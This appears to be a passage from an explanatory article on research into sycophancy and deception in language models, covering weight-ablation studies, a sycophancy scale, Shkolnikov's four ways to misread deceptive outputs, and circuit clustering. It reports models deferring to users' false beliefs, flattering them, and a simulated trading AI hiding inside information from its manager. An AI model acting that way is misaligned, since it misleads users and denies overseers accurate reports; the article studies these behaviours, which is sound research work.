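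### A mechanism with different boundaries from the label

Shapira and colleagues argue that deferring to a user's false belief is part of a broader, mostly useful process of revising answers in response to new information. They had either a user or a reliable source contradict the model's first answer, which was wrong on half the questions. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the reliable source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%, so it was less sycophantic but also less likely to accept good corrections.

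To look for a common mechanism, researchers found the 1,000 weights in each of two open models that contributed most to sycophantic answers, about one in ten million, and set those weights to zero. Factual sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording, and general performance hardly changed. But the models became less likely to accept correct information from experts, reference works and tools.

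When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviors appear to share only part of a mechanism.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that suppressing sycophantic agreement need not impair genuine agreement. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because the two teams tested different abilities. A model that already calculates 18 − 12 as 6 can agree with a user who says so without revising its answer, but a model has to revise its answer to accept an expert's correction.

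Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same weights supported excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal judgments. So the mechanism covers some behavior that nobody would call sycophantic and omits some that testers usually count as sycophancy. Thoroughly explaining a few cases of factual deference could help predict how a model responds to an expert's correction but be little help in predicting flattery.

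Behavioral ratings suggest that sycophancy is more unified. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), developed with 877 human participants, distinguishes uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but finds a common factor behind all three. Three separate mechanisms could also produce a common factor if training on users' approval strengthened all of them, because the three behaviors would then tend to appear in the same models.

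Distinct internal states do not require distinct mechanisms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier could identify the instruction perfectly from the activations, while a judge reading the answers was right only 57.8% of the time. Some of this is unsurprising, since the instructions differed. Without such instructions, the classifier still distinguished situations designed to bring out each motive 96.7% of the time, but those situations also differed in wording. But the three kinds of agreement shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two, and none were specific to either of the others.

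### Four ways to misread a deceptive output

Sorting is harder for deception, because outputs can look deceptive when no deceptive mechanism produced them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four ways to mistake such outputs for evidence of a deceptive mechanism and tests them on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

In deferred commitment, a tester treats a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so a model could not have chosen different options in different runs. When asked afterward, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. A tester who asked several times might conclude that the model was lying about its choice, when it had not made one. When the prompt stated that the secret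 choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of the probability on that option.

Selection misattribution means treating a sampled answer as the one the model favored. The models read a log with seven warnings and answered whether it contained more than five. A model can strongly favor "Yes" and still produce "No" by chance. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five answers to questions of this kind was false. These false answers still mislead users and count toward the rate, but a developer might be able to prevent them by changing the settings.

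A model may also favor a falsehood for reasons unrelated to how the falsehood affects anyone. Utility misattribution is the mistake of assuming that the model favors it for its effect. In a simulated stock-trading task, a model playing an AI that has traded on inside information denies having received any. If the model would also confess to trades it never made, it may simply be bad at reporting what happened.

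One test is to vary whether the denial could mislead anybody. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is good evidence that the manager's knowledge affects the answer, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. With negatively worded questions, it was only 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen.

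The last mistake, emergence misattribution, is to overlook that the prompt or training supplied a deceptive strategy and conclude that the model invented it. Shkolnikov gave the trading AI a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, and in another version also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

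It is unclear what would count as a model's own strategy, since everything a model does depends on its training and its prompt. Shkolnikov accepts that none of these experiments settles the matter. To explain how often a behavior occurs, it is enough to know whether the prompt or training supplied the strategy, because that determines whether a developer would fix it by rewriting the prompt or by retraining.

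### Sorting answers before averaging

The 100 errors in the example are easy to sort. If we write each answer's credits as a pair, with the opinion first, 50 answers are at (1, 0) and 50 at (0, 1). A clustering program would find these two groups, and each group's average would correctly describe every answer in it. The tester can still recover the overall average, (0.5, 0.5), by weighting the two group averages by size.

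Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that skipping this step can mislead researchers who study real networks. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behavior on a task when the rest of the network is disabled. The usual method scores every connection on each example, averages the scores across examples and keeps the connections with the highest averages. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than a baseline with the circuit disabled.

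They deliberately mixed two tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the circuit from the mixture, 98% of the connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. The mixture's circuit still passed both tests, so a researcher who didn't know about the mixing might have reported a single mechanism. Passing the tests on the whole dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles all the examples the same way.

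The problem also arose within single tasks. The researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in seven, neither did.

To address this, they cluster the examples by connection scores before averaging, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, this produced seven clusters, none of which contained examples from both tasks. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer at all, clustering mostly separated the two variants in each pair.

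The program will divide any data into as many clusters as a researcher asks for, and more clusters always fit more tightly. The gap statistic corrects for this by comparing the fit with what the same number of clusters would achieve on data with no real groups:

gap(k) = average log spread within k clusters of structureless data − log spread within k clusters of the real data

A large gap suggests that the clusters are more than an artifact of dividing the data. But when Rai and colleagues used the gap to cluster examples from variants of a single task, they got too many clusters, so they set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had created. Someone studying sycophancy in real conversations wouldn't know that number.

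Clusters should also do better than random groups of the same size. For the seven pairs that didn't transfer, the clusters' circuits showed a clear division between the variants in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two cases. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Errors in the scores also affect the clusters, so two groups may appear only because the scoring method behaves differently on long and short prompts.

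The most useful way to check an explanation of a rate is to change the supposed cause on new prompts. If errors attributed to the user's opinion are really distinct from those attributed to expertise, removing the opinion should correct only the opinion errors. Suppose a program also divides the opinion errors into medical and geographical questions. If removing the opinion corrects both kinds equally, that division may be real in some other sense, but it doesn't help explain why users' opinions raise the error rate.
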